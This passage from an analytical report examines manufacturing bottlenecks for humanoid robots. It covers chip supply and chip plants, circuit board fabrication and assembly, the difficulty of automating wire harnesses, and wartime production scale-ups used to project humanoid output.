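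The dispute is still in court. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). In November 2026, an Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

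Humanoids use the same kinds of parts, so a similar stoppage could halt their production too, but robot makers could protect themselves fairly cheaply by stockpiling. At $500 of chips per robot, a company building 10,000 humanoids a year could keep a year's supply for about $5 million.

### Who works in a chip plant

Chip plants are among the most automated factories. In a modern plant, 300 mm wafers travel in sealed boxes on overhead rails. The boxes dock with machines that load the wafers, process them and send data to a central computer, which controls where each box goes next. A wafer may go through several hundred steps without anyone touching it.

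Plants for smaller, 200 mm wafers are often older, and in many of them workers still carry boxes of wafers between machines. These plants are among the least automated, and they make many power transistors and sensors, including some of the cheapest chips in a robot.

Most people in a modern chip plant look after the machines or the process. Residue builds up inside the chambers that coat and etch wafers, so technicians have to open and clean the chambers, replace worn parts, and run test wafers before production restarts. Much of this work involves reaching into cramped equipment, handling delicate parts and finding leaks, which would be hard for today's robots.

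Process engineers keep the many steps within their limits. If each of 500 steps spoiled 0.1 percent of the chips, only 61 percent would survive. At 0.01 percent per step, 95 percent would survive. Software already makes many small adjustments, but engineers investigate unfamiliar defects and introduce new products. AI may take over much of their analysis before robots can do the maintenance.

Packaging plants cut the wafers into chips, attach them to metal frames or small boards, connect them with fine wires and seal them in plastic. Machines do each of these jobs, while workers typically load materials, clear jams, change tooling and move batches, although newer plants have automated more of the moving. Packaging has traditionally needed more labour than making wafers, which is one reason companies put so much of it in Asia.

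Chip plants employ few people for the size of the investment. Infineon planned about 1,000 jobs at a €5 billion plant in Dresden that makes power chips and other chips, or about €5 million of investment per job. The job count leaves out people at other companies who build and service the plant's equipment.

### Why chips are the classic vitamin part

A humanoid needs little silicon. If its roughly 650 chips have an average area of 10 square millimetres, they cover 6,500 square millimetres, about 9 percent of a 300 mm wafer. Even at the wafer's full thickness, that much silicon weighs less than 12 grams.

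Allowing for waste, one wafer could supply about ten robots. A million humanoids a year would need 100,000 wafers, or about 8,300 a month. Large plants process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so one could meet this demand with only part of its output.

A single plant could not easily make all the chips a robot needs, because power transistors, microcontrollers, memory and AI processors need different processes and often different equipment. A robot workforce would have to run several kinds of plant to supply even a small number of robots, and also make the lithography machines, vacuum pumps and measuring instruments those plants use. Chips would therefore probably be among the last parts that a nearly self-sufficient robot industry stopped importing.

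### Robots with fewer or simpler chips

Designers can use fewer chips by having each one control several motors. A robot hand design from Texas Instruments runs six motors from one microcontroller (Electronics For You's *Humanoid robot hand reference design*). At that ratio, 40 hand motors would need 7 microcontrollers instead of 40. Each motor would still need its own power transistors, and one failed controller could disable six motors.

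Simpler motor control would save more. Instead of adjusting the current smoothly, the electronics can switch it in six steps per magnetic cycle. According to Texas Instruments, this needs less processing power, one current sensor instead of two or three, and a position sensor that only has to detect which 60-degree section the rotor is in. But the coils' field is up to 30 degrees away from its best position, so the torque repeatedly dips by about 13 percent. That would be acceptable in a pump or a wheel, but not in a finger holding a small part. Any joint that has to stop at an exact angle would still need a precise encoder.

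Brushed motors switch their coils with sliding contacts and need only four transistors, but they waste more energy than brushless motors, and the contacts wear out. Texas Instruments says some robot hands use brushed motors, but most new designs are moving to brushless ones.

Slower transistors would also reduce efficiency somewhat. Infineon tested a small 48-volt motor with its electronics switching 20,000 and then 100,000 times a second. The faster switching raised whole-system efficiency from 89 to 96 percent and kept the motor 13°C cooler. This was a manufacturer's test of one motor, so the gain in a typical robot joint could be smaller.

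The AI processor is harder to simplify. Several robots could send their camera images to a shared computer elsewhere in the factory, which would reduce the number of advanced chips needed but not eliminate them. The robots' joints would still need local control, and the robots would have to stop or fall back on simple behaviour if the connection failed.

Robots that repeat a fixed movement don't need an AI processor. In 1974 the Swedish company ASEA, which later became part of ABB, introduced an electric arm controlled by an Intel 8008, a processor with about 3,500 transistors. A robot industry that could make only chips of that kind could still build simple arms for loading and welding, but its robots would lack the vision and adaptability needed for repairs and unfamiliar jobs.

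Replacing chips entirely would be much harder, even with the vacuum tubes that Ellery proposes for lunar machines. At 1 watt per tube, a processor with 3,500 tubes would use 3.5 kilowatts and drain the 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery of Tesla's Optimus in about 40 minutes, even if the robot stayed still. Tubes would be more practical in a fixed machine with mains power and a very simple controller.

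## Making and populating circuit boards

Machines solder a robot's chips to circuit boards, which hold the chips in place and connect them to each other. This is the most automated part of assembling a robot. Machines place tens of thousands of parts an hour, while people mainly supply the machines, check doubtful results and make repairs.

### From copper sheet to bare board

A circuit board is a stack of glass fibre and resin with thin copper lines on and between the layers. AdvancedPCB's *The PCB Fabrication Process* (2026) and VSE's *PCB Fabrication* describe the main steps for a board with several layers:

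1. A machine coats a copper-covered sheet with a light-sensitive film and exposes the wiring pattern on it. Developing the film leaves a protective layer over the copper that will stay.
2. A chemical bath etches away the rest of the copper. Cameras check the pattern, because nobody can repair an inner layer once it is inside the board.
3. Workers or machines stack the sheets with uncured resin between them, and a hot press laminates the stack.
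4. A drill makes the holes, typically 0.13 mm wider than their final size to leave room for plating.
5. Chemical baths clean resin out of the holes and plate them with copper, which connects the layers.
6. The factory images and etches the outer surfaces in much the same way.
7. A machine adds solder mask, a coating that keeps solder off everything except the pads where parts will go. A thin metal finish protects the pads.
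8. Probes test the wiring for breaks and short circuits, and a cutter separates the boards, since one large panel usually holds several.

In many plants people still carry panels between these machines, which takes labour and damages boards. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, an American maker of power-grid equipment, opened its own board plant in Idaho in 2023. Its engineering director said in *A Look Inside SEL's New PCB Factory* (Matties, 2023) that handling damage is typically the most common defect at board makers, and that the company automated mainly to improve quality.

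Whelen Engineering, which makes warning lights for vehicles and aircraft, went further at a $12 million plant in New Hampshire. Stepinski, who designed the plant, explains in *21st Century PCB FAB Factory Design Which Eliminates Regional Cost Advantages* that panels pass through 38 linked machines without anyone carrying them. A camera built into the machine that prints the wiring pattern checks the pattern before etching. When The PCB Magazine (2015) visited, two operators were working where an ordinary plant would have had eight to ten.

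Holden (2020) writes in *The eSmart Factory Comes to PCB Fabrication* that the plant has "no production workers", but Stepinski lists seven technicians. Two run the line, and a third backs up one of them. The other four handle drilling and cutting, stacking and pressing, testing and shipping, and maintenance. An industry veteran told I-Connect007, a trade publisher, that fewer than 20 people ran the plant across all shifts.

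Whelen's line can process 18 multilayer panels an hour. A standard panel measures 18 by 24 inches, which leaves room for about 35 boards the size of Texas Instruments' 70 mm joint board. The line could therefore make about 630 of these boards an hour, enough for about 21 humanoids with 30 body joints each. But 96 percent of its panels had only two copper layers when Stepinski wrote. Multilayer boards would need much more stacking and pressing, which the plant does outside the automatic line.

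The same industry veteran also said that Whelen's method of printing the wiring pattern was reliable only for lines about 0.1 mm wide, too coarse for the dense boards around an advanced processor. A Whelen affiliate has since planned a separate plant for such dense boards, according to New Hampshire's business finance authority, NHBFA (2024).

### Putting the parts on

Making robots also requires machines that attach parts to the circuit boards. A typical assembly line has a solder paste printer, a paste inspection machine, two placement machines, an oven and an optical inspection machine (I-Connect007, 2024).

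The printer pushes solder paste through a stencil, a thin metal sheet with an opening over each pad. One printer from the assembly equipment maker ASMPT (2026) has a core cycle time of 6.5 seconds. The next machine measures the paste, because too little can leave a weak joint and too much can connect two pads.

The head of a placement machine then uses suction nozzles to pick up parts from feeders, which usually hold them on reels of tape. Cameras check the parts' positions before the head sets them down. The fastest head in ASMPT's *A new era* (2026) places up to 52,500 parts an hour, or nearly 15 a second, with about 99.7 percent of them within 0.025 mm of the target.

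The oven melts the paste, which solidifies into solder joints as the board cools. An optical inspection machine checks for missing, crooked or badly soldered parts. It cannot inspect solder hidden under a chip, so factories X-ray those connections. This check matters for the boards that drive the motors in a robot's joints, because many power transistors shed heat through a pad underneath, and gas bubbles in the solder there can make them overheat.

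The number of parts on a board largely determines how long placement takes. In a field test of ASMPT's machine, the German manufacturer Zollner placed 7.3 million parts on 25,000 boards, or 292 per board. A joint board may have a similar number. The estimate below assumes 292 parts and half the head's maximum speed, because real boards include parts that take longer to place. For the oven, it uses the maximum speed given in Binghamton University's *Electronics Assembly*, which describes a university production line.

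| Step | Time for one board | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paste printing | 15 seconds | 6.5-second core cycle, with an allowance for printing |
| Paste inspection | 10 seconds | Assumption |
| Placement | 40 seconds | 292 parts at 26,250 an hour |
| Oven | 5 minutes | 3 m of oven at 0.6 m a minute |
| Optical inspection | 15 seconds | Assumption |
| Total | 6 minutes 20 seconds | |

A board with parts on both sides goes through twice, which brings the total to nearly 13 minutes. Electrical tests and X-rays would add more time.

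The line can finish boards much faster than one every six minutes because several are in the oven at once. Placement limits the line to one board every 40 seconds, so the 30 joint boards in one humanoid take 20 minutes of the line's time. Making the joint boards for a million humanoids a year would take about 56 such lines running 6,000 hours each, or fewer with more placement heads per line.

These lines need few people for their output. An old benchmark in I-Connect007 gives an average of 4.6 million parts a year per machine operator or inspector. At 2,000 working hours a year, one humanoid's joint boards would take about four hours of labor, compared with the rough estimate of 36 hours for its strain wave gears. The gear estimate includes researchers and office staff, which exaggerates the difference, but the benchmark predates the latest machines, which need less attention.

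### How many boards fail

Even a very low defect rate leaves a lot of repair work. Alternative Manufacturing, Inc.'s *AMI Achieves 52 Consecutive Weeks of First Pass Yield Rates Above 98.72%* (2025) reports that fewer than 1.28 percent of the American assembler's boards failed at the first attempt. If those boards had 292 parts each, that would be at most 44 faults per million parts.

A humanoid has many boards, though. At a 1.28 percent failure rate, the chance that all 30 joint boards pass is

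0.9872³⁰ ≈ 0.68

About a third of robots would therefore need at least one board repaired or replaced before assembly. At a million robots a year, 384,000 boards would need repair or replacement annually.

To replace a faulty chip, a technician or machine heats it until the solder melts, lifts it off, cleans the pads and solders on a new one. Machines can control the heating and align the new chip accurately. Finding the cause of a fault is less routine, since a dead board could have a bad chip, a cracked joint or a break inside the board. In *Mobile Production Tech*, an advertisement for a job in Illinois, Federal Signal seeks someone who can build, inspect, test, repair and troubleshoot circuit boards. A robot factory could avoid some of this work by scrapping cheap boards, but it would use more chips and materials.

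### Loading, changeovers and awkward parts

People also keep the line supplied. Before it switches to a new product, workers load feeders, change the stencil, adjust the conveyor width and check the machine programs and oven temperatures, according to Elisa IndustrIQ, a software supplier. The best contract manufacturers aim to do this in under 10 minutes, I-Connect007 reports. They prepare the feeders in advance, so workers still do that part of the job, but away from the line.

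In September 2026, ASMPT introduced equipment that automatically changes the stencil and the squeegees, the blades that push the paste. The operator only removes the old set and inserts a prepared one. ASMPT's *Over 80 percent less operator time during a changeover* (2026) says this cuts an operator's time at the printer from about four minutes to 30 seconds per changeover. With ten changeovers a day, that would save 35 minutes. These are the manufacturer's figures, and they leave out the time to prepare the set.

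Robots can also change the feeders. Fuji, a Japanese manufacturer, sells a placement machine with a robot that takes feeders from a storage station on the line and swaps them according to the production schedule (Electronics Online's *FUJI Smart Factory Platform NXTR A model* (2025)). Somebody still has to fill the station. A driverless vehicle could bring the reels, but threading flexible tape into a feeder takes more dexterity than delivering a reel.

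A factory dedicated to robot joint boards would need few changeovers, because it could make the same board for weeks. Such long runs are harder today because robot designs change quickly and each maker has its own.

Some large connectors, coils and capacitors have wire legs that must go through holes in the board, and a bent leg can stop the part from going in. VentureOutsource's *Setting up electronics manufacturing SMT PCB assembly lines* describes a typical factory that solders these parts, and does some assembly by hand, after the automatic line. Machines are taking over more of this work. ASMPT's larger placement machine handles odd-shaped parts up to 55 mm tall, and AEI reports that Fuji sells machines for inserting parts with legs. Designers can also choose parts that sit flat on the board.

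### Sorting real faults from false alarms

Optical inspection machines reject many good boards because factories set them cautiously. A worker then checks whether each rejected board is really faulty. AI could take over this job, but it would have to miss very few real defects.

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested AI on solder joints that an inspection machine had flagged. About 99 percent of the flags were false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure in this case, because a program that dismissed every alarm would be about 99 percent accurate and miss every defect. Their targets were instead for the AI to dismiss at least 40 percent of the false alarms and miss no more than 1 percent of the real defects.

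They trained several models on the first half of the data, holding back a random fifth of that half for testing. Two models met both targets on average. Pfab and Rothering then tried those two on the second half, in the order the factory had recorded it:

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At least 40% | At most 1% |
| Balanced random forest, later data | 42–78% | 5–9% |
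| Random forest, later data | 40–76% | 10–15% |

Both models still saved a lot of checking, but they missed far too many defects. The data changed over time, so a random sample from the early months was a poor guide to later ones. Regular retraining might help, but people would have to keep labelling examples, and nobody looks at a board once the AI has dismissed its alarm. Pfab and Rothering suggest having people check a random sample.

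They used fairly simple models that worked from the inspection machine's measurements. Newer systems analyse the images directly, but there are few faulty boards to train them on, and layouts differ between products. *UniPCB* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial images of defects to make up for the shortage of real ones.

A second AI check can also reduce the number of good products rejected by mistake. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a three-stage system for inspecting semiconductors. In tests, 1.8 percent of the units that the last stage accepted were faulty. That share would be lower on a production line with fewer faulty units. The paper warns that filtering out too many alarms can hide real defects.

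### Electronics factories with few workers

Everwin Precision Technology, a Chinese manufacturer that processes electronics parts, went from about 650 employees to 60 while making almost three times as many pieces, according to Vision Systems Design. Output per employee therefore rose about thirtyfold. The remaining staff were mostly engineers and accountants, and the company expected to need only about 20 people eventually. However, the Vision Systems Design report does not show that Everwin assembles circuit boards.

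Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, cut the workforce at one of its factories from 110,000 to 50,000, Fortune (2016) reported. It also has lights-out workshops, including one in Shenzhen that raised production efficiency by 30 percent. A Foxconn executive told KrASIA that such a factory is not unmanned, because people still make decisions.

An unstaffed workshop is often only a small part of its site. According to a Zhengzhou newspaper report from January 2025, one workshop at Foxconn's Zhengzhou complex runs without people from storage to shipping, but the complex had recently hired 50,000 people in two weeks.

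Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, which can make 10 million phones a year, comes closer to automating a whole product. The Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Productivity and Precision... 'Next-Generation Manufacturing Systems'* reports that every process is automatic, from circuit board assembly to final testing. But the newspaper also says that robots handle "most operations", and VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that Xiaomi's chief executive claimed full automation only for "key processes". Neither article gives the number of staff.

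### Materials and machines from outside

Even a board factory without workers would depend on many suppliers. It would buy plating and etching chemicals, as well as laminate, which other plants make from glass cloth, resin and copper foil. The assembly line would need solder paste, a mixture of fine metal powder and flux. I-Connect007 reports that the industry's trade body called copper foil essential when the United States put a 50 percent tariff on imported foil in 2025.

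Recycling can reduce some of these purchases. Whelen's plant reuses its water and recovers copper from its etching bath at 99.99 percent purity. This reduces waste but does not replace the copper that leaves the plant in the boards.

The equipment can be harder to get than the materials. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories had to search worldwide for some of its machines, and only two companies made one of the types it needed. Placement machines are themselves precision robots, with motors, position sensors, cameras and control chips. ASMPT's machine uses linear motors, which move the head directly along a track and usually contain rare-earth magnets.

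A robot industry would need few placement machines. At half speed, 56 placement heads could populate the joint boards for a million humanoids a year, so importing the machines would be practical for a long time. Their nozzles, feeders and moving parts would still wear out, so the robots maintaining them would need replacement parts and the skill to realign a machine to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

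## Wiring, cables and other flexible parts

Flexible parts are the least automated part of making a robot. Machines can put hundreds of components on a circuit board in under a minute, but people usually make and install the wire harnesses that connect the boards. A wire harness is a bundle of cut, crimped and routed cables that carries power and signals through a machine. Most of the evidence comes from cars, whose harnesses are much larger than a robot's but pose similar problems.

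### Why programs for rigid parts fail

An ordinary industrial robot replays a list of positions that an engineer has taught it. This works for a rigid part because six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, give the location of every point on it. A cable has no fixed shape, so six numbers are not enough to describe it. *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cable as a chain of short rigid links with three hinges at each connection. A chain of 20 links needs 63 numbers, six for the first link and three for each of the 19 connections.

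A robot cannot easily measure a cable's full shape. The gripper and other cables block the camera's view, and *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found depth cameras unreliable for thin or shiny objects such as cables and solder pads. The shape also changes as the robot moves, because the cable sags, slides and catches on things. A stiff cable stores force when it bends and can spring back when the robot lets go. Loose cables tangle, and pulling on a tangle may tighten it.

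Cables also buckle when a robot pushes them from too far back. The force a cable can take before buckling falls with the square of its free length, so gripping it 10 mm from the tip instead of 40 mm lets the robot push 16 times as hard. But a gripper that close hides the tip and may not fit between neighbouring parts. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that some carmakers forbid gripping the wires at all because of the risk of damage. In those cases the robot has to hold the plug.

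### How factories make a harness

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and stripping | Wire is cut to length and loses the insulation at its ends | Machines |
| Crimping | A press squeezes a metal terminal onto each bare end | Machines |
| Connector insertion | Each terminal clicks into its own hole in a plastic housing | Machines for simple connectors, people for many others |
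| Routing | The wires follow a path between pegs on a large board | People |
| Taping | Tape, sleeves and clips hold the bundle together | Mostly people |
| Testing | An electrical tester checks every connection | A machine, after a person plugs in the harness |

Machines handle wires well while each one is separate, but even then, inserting them into a connector gets harder as the housing fills up, because the wires already in place leave the robot less room for the next one. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Harness Automation* describes a project in which Nissan and the University of Tennessee repeatedly inserted a 1.6 mm terminal into a 1.8 mm opening, which leaves 0.1 mm on each side.

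People carried out about 85 percent of harness-making operations in 2020, according to Siemens' *Modernizing wire harness manufacturing with a model based approach* (2020). That share had probably changed little for decades. *Flexible solution for wiring harness assembly with industrial robots* (1993) reports that people did everything except prepare the individual wires.

The reasons are partly economic. According to Komax's *Focus on higher automation*, harness makers moved production to countries with low wages, and some have since moved it again, for example from Romania to North Africa. Komax argues that this strategy is reaching its limits, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells wire-processing machines. Harnesses also vary a great deal. *Design of an Automated Wiring Harness Manufacturing Machine* (Liesén Gullmander and Márkus-Johansson, 2026) describes truck configurations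 as practically endless, and a machine is harder to justify if it makes only a few copies of each design.

### Fitting flexible parts into a body

Installing a harness is at least as hard to automate as making one. Car harnesses can be up to seven metres long, according to ARENA2036, and some weigh about 40 kg. *Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness Assembly* (2023) describes a car plant where machines prepared the packed harness and lifting equipment moved it into the car. Workers then untangled, routed, fastened and connected it by hand.

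A humanoid's harness is much smaller and lighter, but it has to pass through joints that keep moving. Suppose a cable runs 20 mm from the centre of a knee that bends by 120 degrees. The length it needs changes by up to

20 mm × 2.09 radians ≈ 42 mm

A cable that crosses a robot's knee pulls on its connectors each time the knee bends if it has too little slack, and can get caught in the joint if it has too much. At one stride a second, the knee bends the cable 3.6 million times in 1,000 hours. An installer has to get the slack, the twist and the position of each clip right, often in a narrow space, and a mistake may not show up until the robot has walked for weeks.

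Other flexible parts are also hard to fit. A rubber seal has to sit in its groove without twisting, and a sharp edge can nick it on the way in. A drive belt has to stretch over its pulleys and end up at the right tension. Machines can do both jobs on open, rigid parts made in large numbers, but reaching into a half-built robot is harder.

Fabric covers, or skins, may be the hardest flexible parts to handle. Even separating two pieces of cloth is hard for a humanoid, because too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it (People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026)). To fit a skin, a robot must also stretch it evenly and close it without trapping a fold in a joint. A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by using hard plastic covers.

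### What robots have managed in experiments

Tao and colleagues, at Nvidia and the University of California, San Diego, tested cable routing. Their robot picked up one end of a nylon rope and threaded it through one to three U-shaped clips. It had learned by trial and error in thousands of parallel simulations, without human demonstrations. It succeeded in all 24 trials with one clip, 22 of 24 with two and 18 of 24 with three.

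In an earlier study of the three-clip task, a fixed script succeeded in 5 of 24 trials and a system that imitated people succeeded in 12. The comparison is imperfect because Tao and colleagues gave their robot the clips' positions. Their robot failed mostly when neighbouring clips pointed in very different directions, which forced the cable to bend sharply. Its successes fell to 14 with a thicker HDMI cable. *CaRoBio* (2025) reports the same weakness in a different system, which succeeded in 31 of 35 trials with fairly stiff cables.

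Kernbach and colleagues trained a robot arm to insert connectors. A person used a hand controller to guide the arm through 300 insertions of each connector, and a neural network learned to predict the forces from camera images and force readings. The trained robot inserted a car-door connector in all 90 trials, and its success rate averaged 92.8 percent across five connectors. In most failures, the plug caught on the edge of the socket and stayed there.

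These results cover only part of the job. The robot started with the plug already in its gripper, and a trial counted as a success before the plug had latched or made electrical contact. The perfect score also doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a robot that fails 3 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of completing 90 trials without one.

Kim and colleagues went further by testing their system on a working motor line at the South Korean company Neuromeka. Machines already wound the coils and welded the motors, but workers inserted three cables into each motor's circuit board and soldered them. The new station had one arm with a gripper and one with a soldering iron. The gap between the cable tip and its hole was only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

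The station used fixed movements for predictable steps and learned ones for picking up the motor, inserting the cables and positioning the iron. When a force sensor under the motor detected that a cable was stuck, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) similarly uses scripts for the approach and learning for the insertion of an industrial connector with tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 mm.

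| Experiment | Robot and sensing | Training data | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, three clips | Franka arm, stereo camera | Simulation only | 18 of 24 (75%) | 87 seconds, with no human comparison |
| Kernbach and colleagues, five connectors | UR5e arm, webcam, force sensor | 300 demonstrations per connector, about an hour | 92.8%, with 90 trials per connector | About 10% slower than a person |
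| Kim and colleagues, insertion and soldering | Two arms, colour cameras, force sensor | Less than 20 minutes per task | 322 of 324 (99.4%) | 159 seconds per motor, against 141 for a person |

Neuromeka's station made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds including pauses when people came near. That is about 21 an hour, roughly the same as a worker who takes the ten-minute break each hour that Kim and colleagues assume. But people still loaded the motors and cables, removed the finished motors and repaired the two failures. The short training time also does not include more than a year of development and on-site integration.

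Harness makers are starting to buy such systems. In June 2026, the Chinese harness maker THB agreed to put robots from Tashi Zhihang into its factories. ChinaTechNews' *China Claims Initial Scale Deployment Achievement of Embodied AI* (2026) calls this the first large-scale use of AI robots in the car harness industry. The agreement shows commercial interest, but not how much of the work the robots can do.

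### How reliable each step has to be

Kernbach and colleagues say industrial automation needs success rates close to 100 percent. As with a humanoid's circuit boards, even a low failure rate adds up over many steps. If a robot body needs 50 cable and connector steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all succeed is p⁵⁰.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 50 succeed |
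|---|---|
| 92.8%, the average for the five connectors | 2.4% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99.4%, the rate on the motor line | 73% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

To build 99 percent of robots correctly the first time, the line could fail at only about one step in 5,000. None of the three experiments ran enough trials to measure a failure rate that low.

People also get some movements wrong. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoids succeed 98 percent of the time at a nut-fitting station, about one percentage point below people. At 99 percent per step, a person would get through 50 steps without a mistake only 61 percent of the time. People can still do the whole job reliably because they usually notice when a plug has not clicked in and push it again.

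A robot can gain a lot from doing the same. Suppose it succeeds on 92.8 percent of first attempts, notices 95 percent of its failures and retries each of those once with the same chance of success. Its failure rate per step falls from 7.2 to about 0.85 percent, and its chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 2.4 to 65 percent.

Failures that the robot does not detect are therefore a particular problem. Both failures on the motor line happened because the software registered a cable as fully inserted too early, so the robot did not retry. An operator found them during routine inspection, and each took about 47 seconds to repair. A loose plug inside a finished humanoid could take much longer to find and reach.

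### Designing the wiring away

Engineers can also change the product so that a robot has fewer flexible parts to handle. The Next2OEM project, led by Audi, did this with the harness for a car's centre console. Audi's project leader, Ingo Busche, says much of harness manufacturing and assembly today is no more than about 10 percent automated. The project's demonstrator reached about 90 percent.

According to Komax, which supplied much of the equipment, the demonstrator's machines processed the wires, twisted some into pairs, and taped and tested the harness. Electronics Media's *Next2OEM* reports that the connector maker TE Connectivity helped develop a connector shape that robot grippers could hold. But the harness was small, with a parts list of only 85 lines. In Komax's *Complete automation requires a revolution*, Busche says that automation is hardly possible at the moment for the larger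 harnesses that carmakers customise for each buyer.

Shorter wiring also helps. BMW's Neue Klasse cars connect each component to a nearby controller instead of running separate wires across the car. This removes 600 metres of wire and makes the harness about 30 percent lighter, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. BMW also splits the harness into sections that are easier to install.

Robots can similarly use fewer wires if the drive electronics are in each joint and the joints are connected by a shared data bus, a cable that carries messages for all of them. Suppose an arm has seven motors, each with three power wires and six encoder wires. If the electronics are in the torso, 63 wires have to pass through the shoulder. If they are in the joints, two power wires and two data wires could be enough, but one broken wire can disable every joint beyond it.

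A higher voltage allows the remaining power wires to be thinner. A 1-kilowatt joint draws about 42 amperes at 24 volts and 21 at 48 volts. Halving the current cuts the heat produced in the same wire to a quarter, so the 48-volt robot can use a quarter of the copper for the same loss. Thinner wires bend more easily and take up less space in a joint. Above about 60 volts, designers usually have to add more protection against electric shock.

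Flexible printed circuits replace a bundle of wires with copper lines on a thin plastic film. A factory can etch them much like rigid boards, which removes most of the cutting, crimping and routing that wires need. A robot still has to thread the film through the new robot's body and plug it in, and the copper can crack if it bends too sharply or too often.

Designers can also build conductors into the structure, for example as metal tracks on a plastic housing, but a damaged track inside a robot's limb could mean replacing the whole limb. A 1993 pilot station took a simpler approach, using an industrial robot to lay each wire directly into the case of a fluorescent light, with no separate harness. In early tests, this was cheaper than the traditional method. Unlike a robot, though, a fluorescent light has only a few wires and no moving joints.

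Plug-together joint modules, such as the catalogue actuators in the Arcadian humanoid, are probably the most practical option for robots. Each arrives as one tested unit, so final assembly needs only bolts and a few connectors. The fine wiring moves to the actuator factory, where a station like Neuromeka's can repeat one task thousands of times in an open fixture. If modules cut the flexible steps in final assembly from 50 to 10, an assembly robot with the motor line's 99.4 percent success rate at each step would complete them all 94 percent of the time instead of 73 percent.

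## How fast factories have scaled up in the past

The industries that make robot parts could all grow, but it would take time. The best guide to how long is the record of industries that suddenly had to make far more of a complicated product, as aircraft and tank makers did in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière use that record, current robot output and factory building times to project how many humanoid robots the world could make by the end of 2030.

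### Robot production today

The table gives their estimates of world output in 2025 and of how long yearly output took to double between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts this doubling time to a yearly multiplier:

multiplier = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
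| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |

Quadrupeds are four-legged robots used mainly for inspection, security and surveillance. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robot arms are a mature product, and their output grows slowly. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies a doubling time of more than nine years.

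The humanoid trend cannot continue for long. If output kept quadrupling every year, the world would make about 17 billion humanoids in 2035, or two per person. Fast growth is much easier from a tiny base. A few companies can go from hundreds of robots to thousands by adding workstations, but going from 500,000 to 1 million would require new gear factories. Denain and Rivière also point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable.

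Growth in 2026 has been slightly slower than the trend. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of about seven months. PrimeBOT's deliveries, which began in October, could push the total higher.

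Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), while a Chinese industry report put China's shipments alone above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Small robots may explain much of the gap. Counterpoint Research credits UBTech with about 1,000 humanoids, so it apparently leaves out the roughly 15,000 smaller ones the company sold. Adding those to Counterpoint's total gives about 37,000.

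Few of these robots work in industry. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, performance, research and training data collection. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total for the two categories.

### Six sudden expansions

To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up growth, Denain and Rivière looked at six products whose makers had to expand because of a war. For each, they compared the yearly multiplier before and after the shock. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it.

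| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

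FPV ("first-person view") drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range fits the planes, tanks and shells. It leaves out synthetic rubber, which the United States built up from almost nothing over four years, and drones, whose production growth sped up less.

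Denain and Rivière then apply the speed-up to robots. Quadruped output now multiplies by 2.3 each year. A shock would raise that multiplier to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double in roughly five to seven months. Their own estimate of the doubling time is five to eight months for quadrupeds, and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

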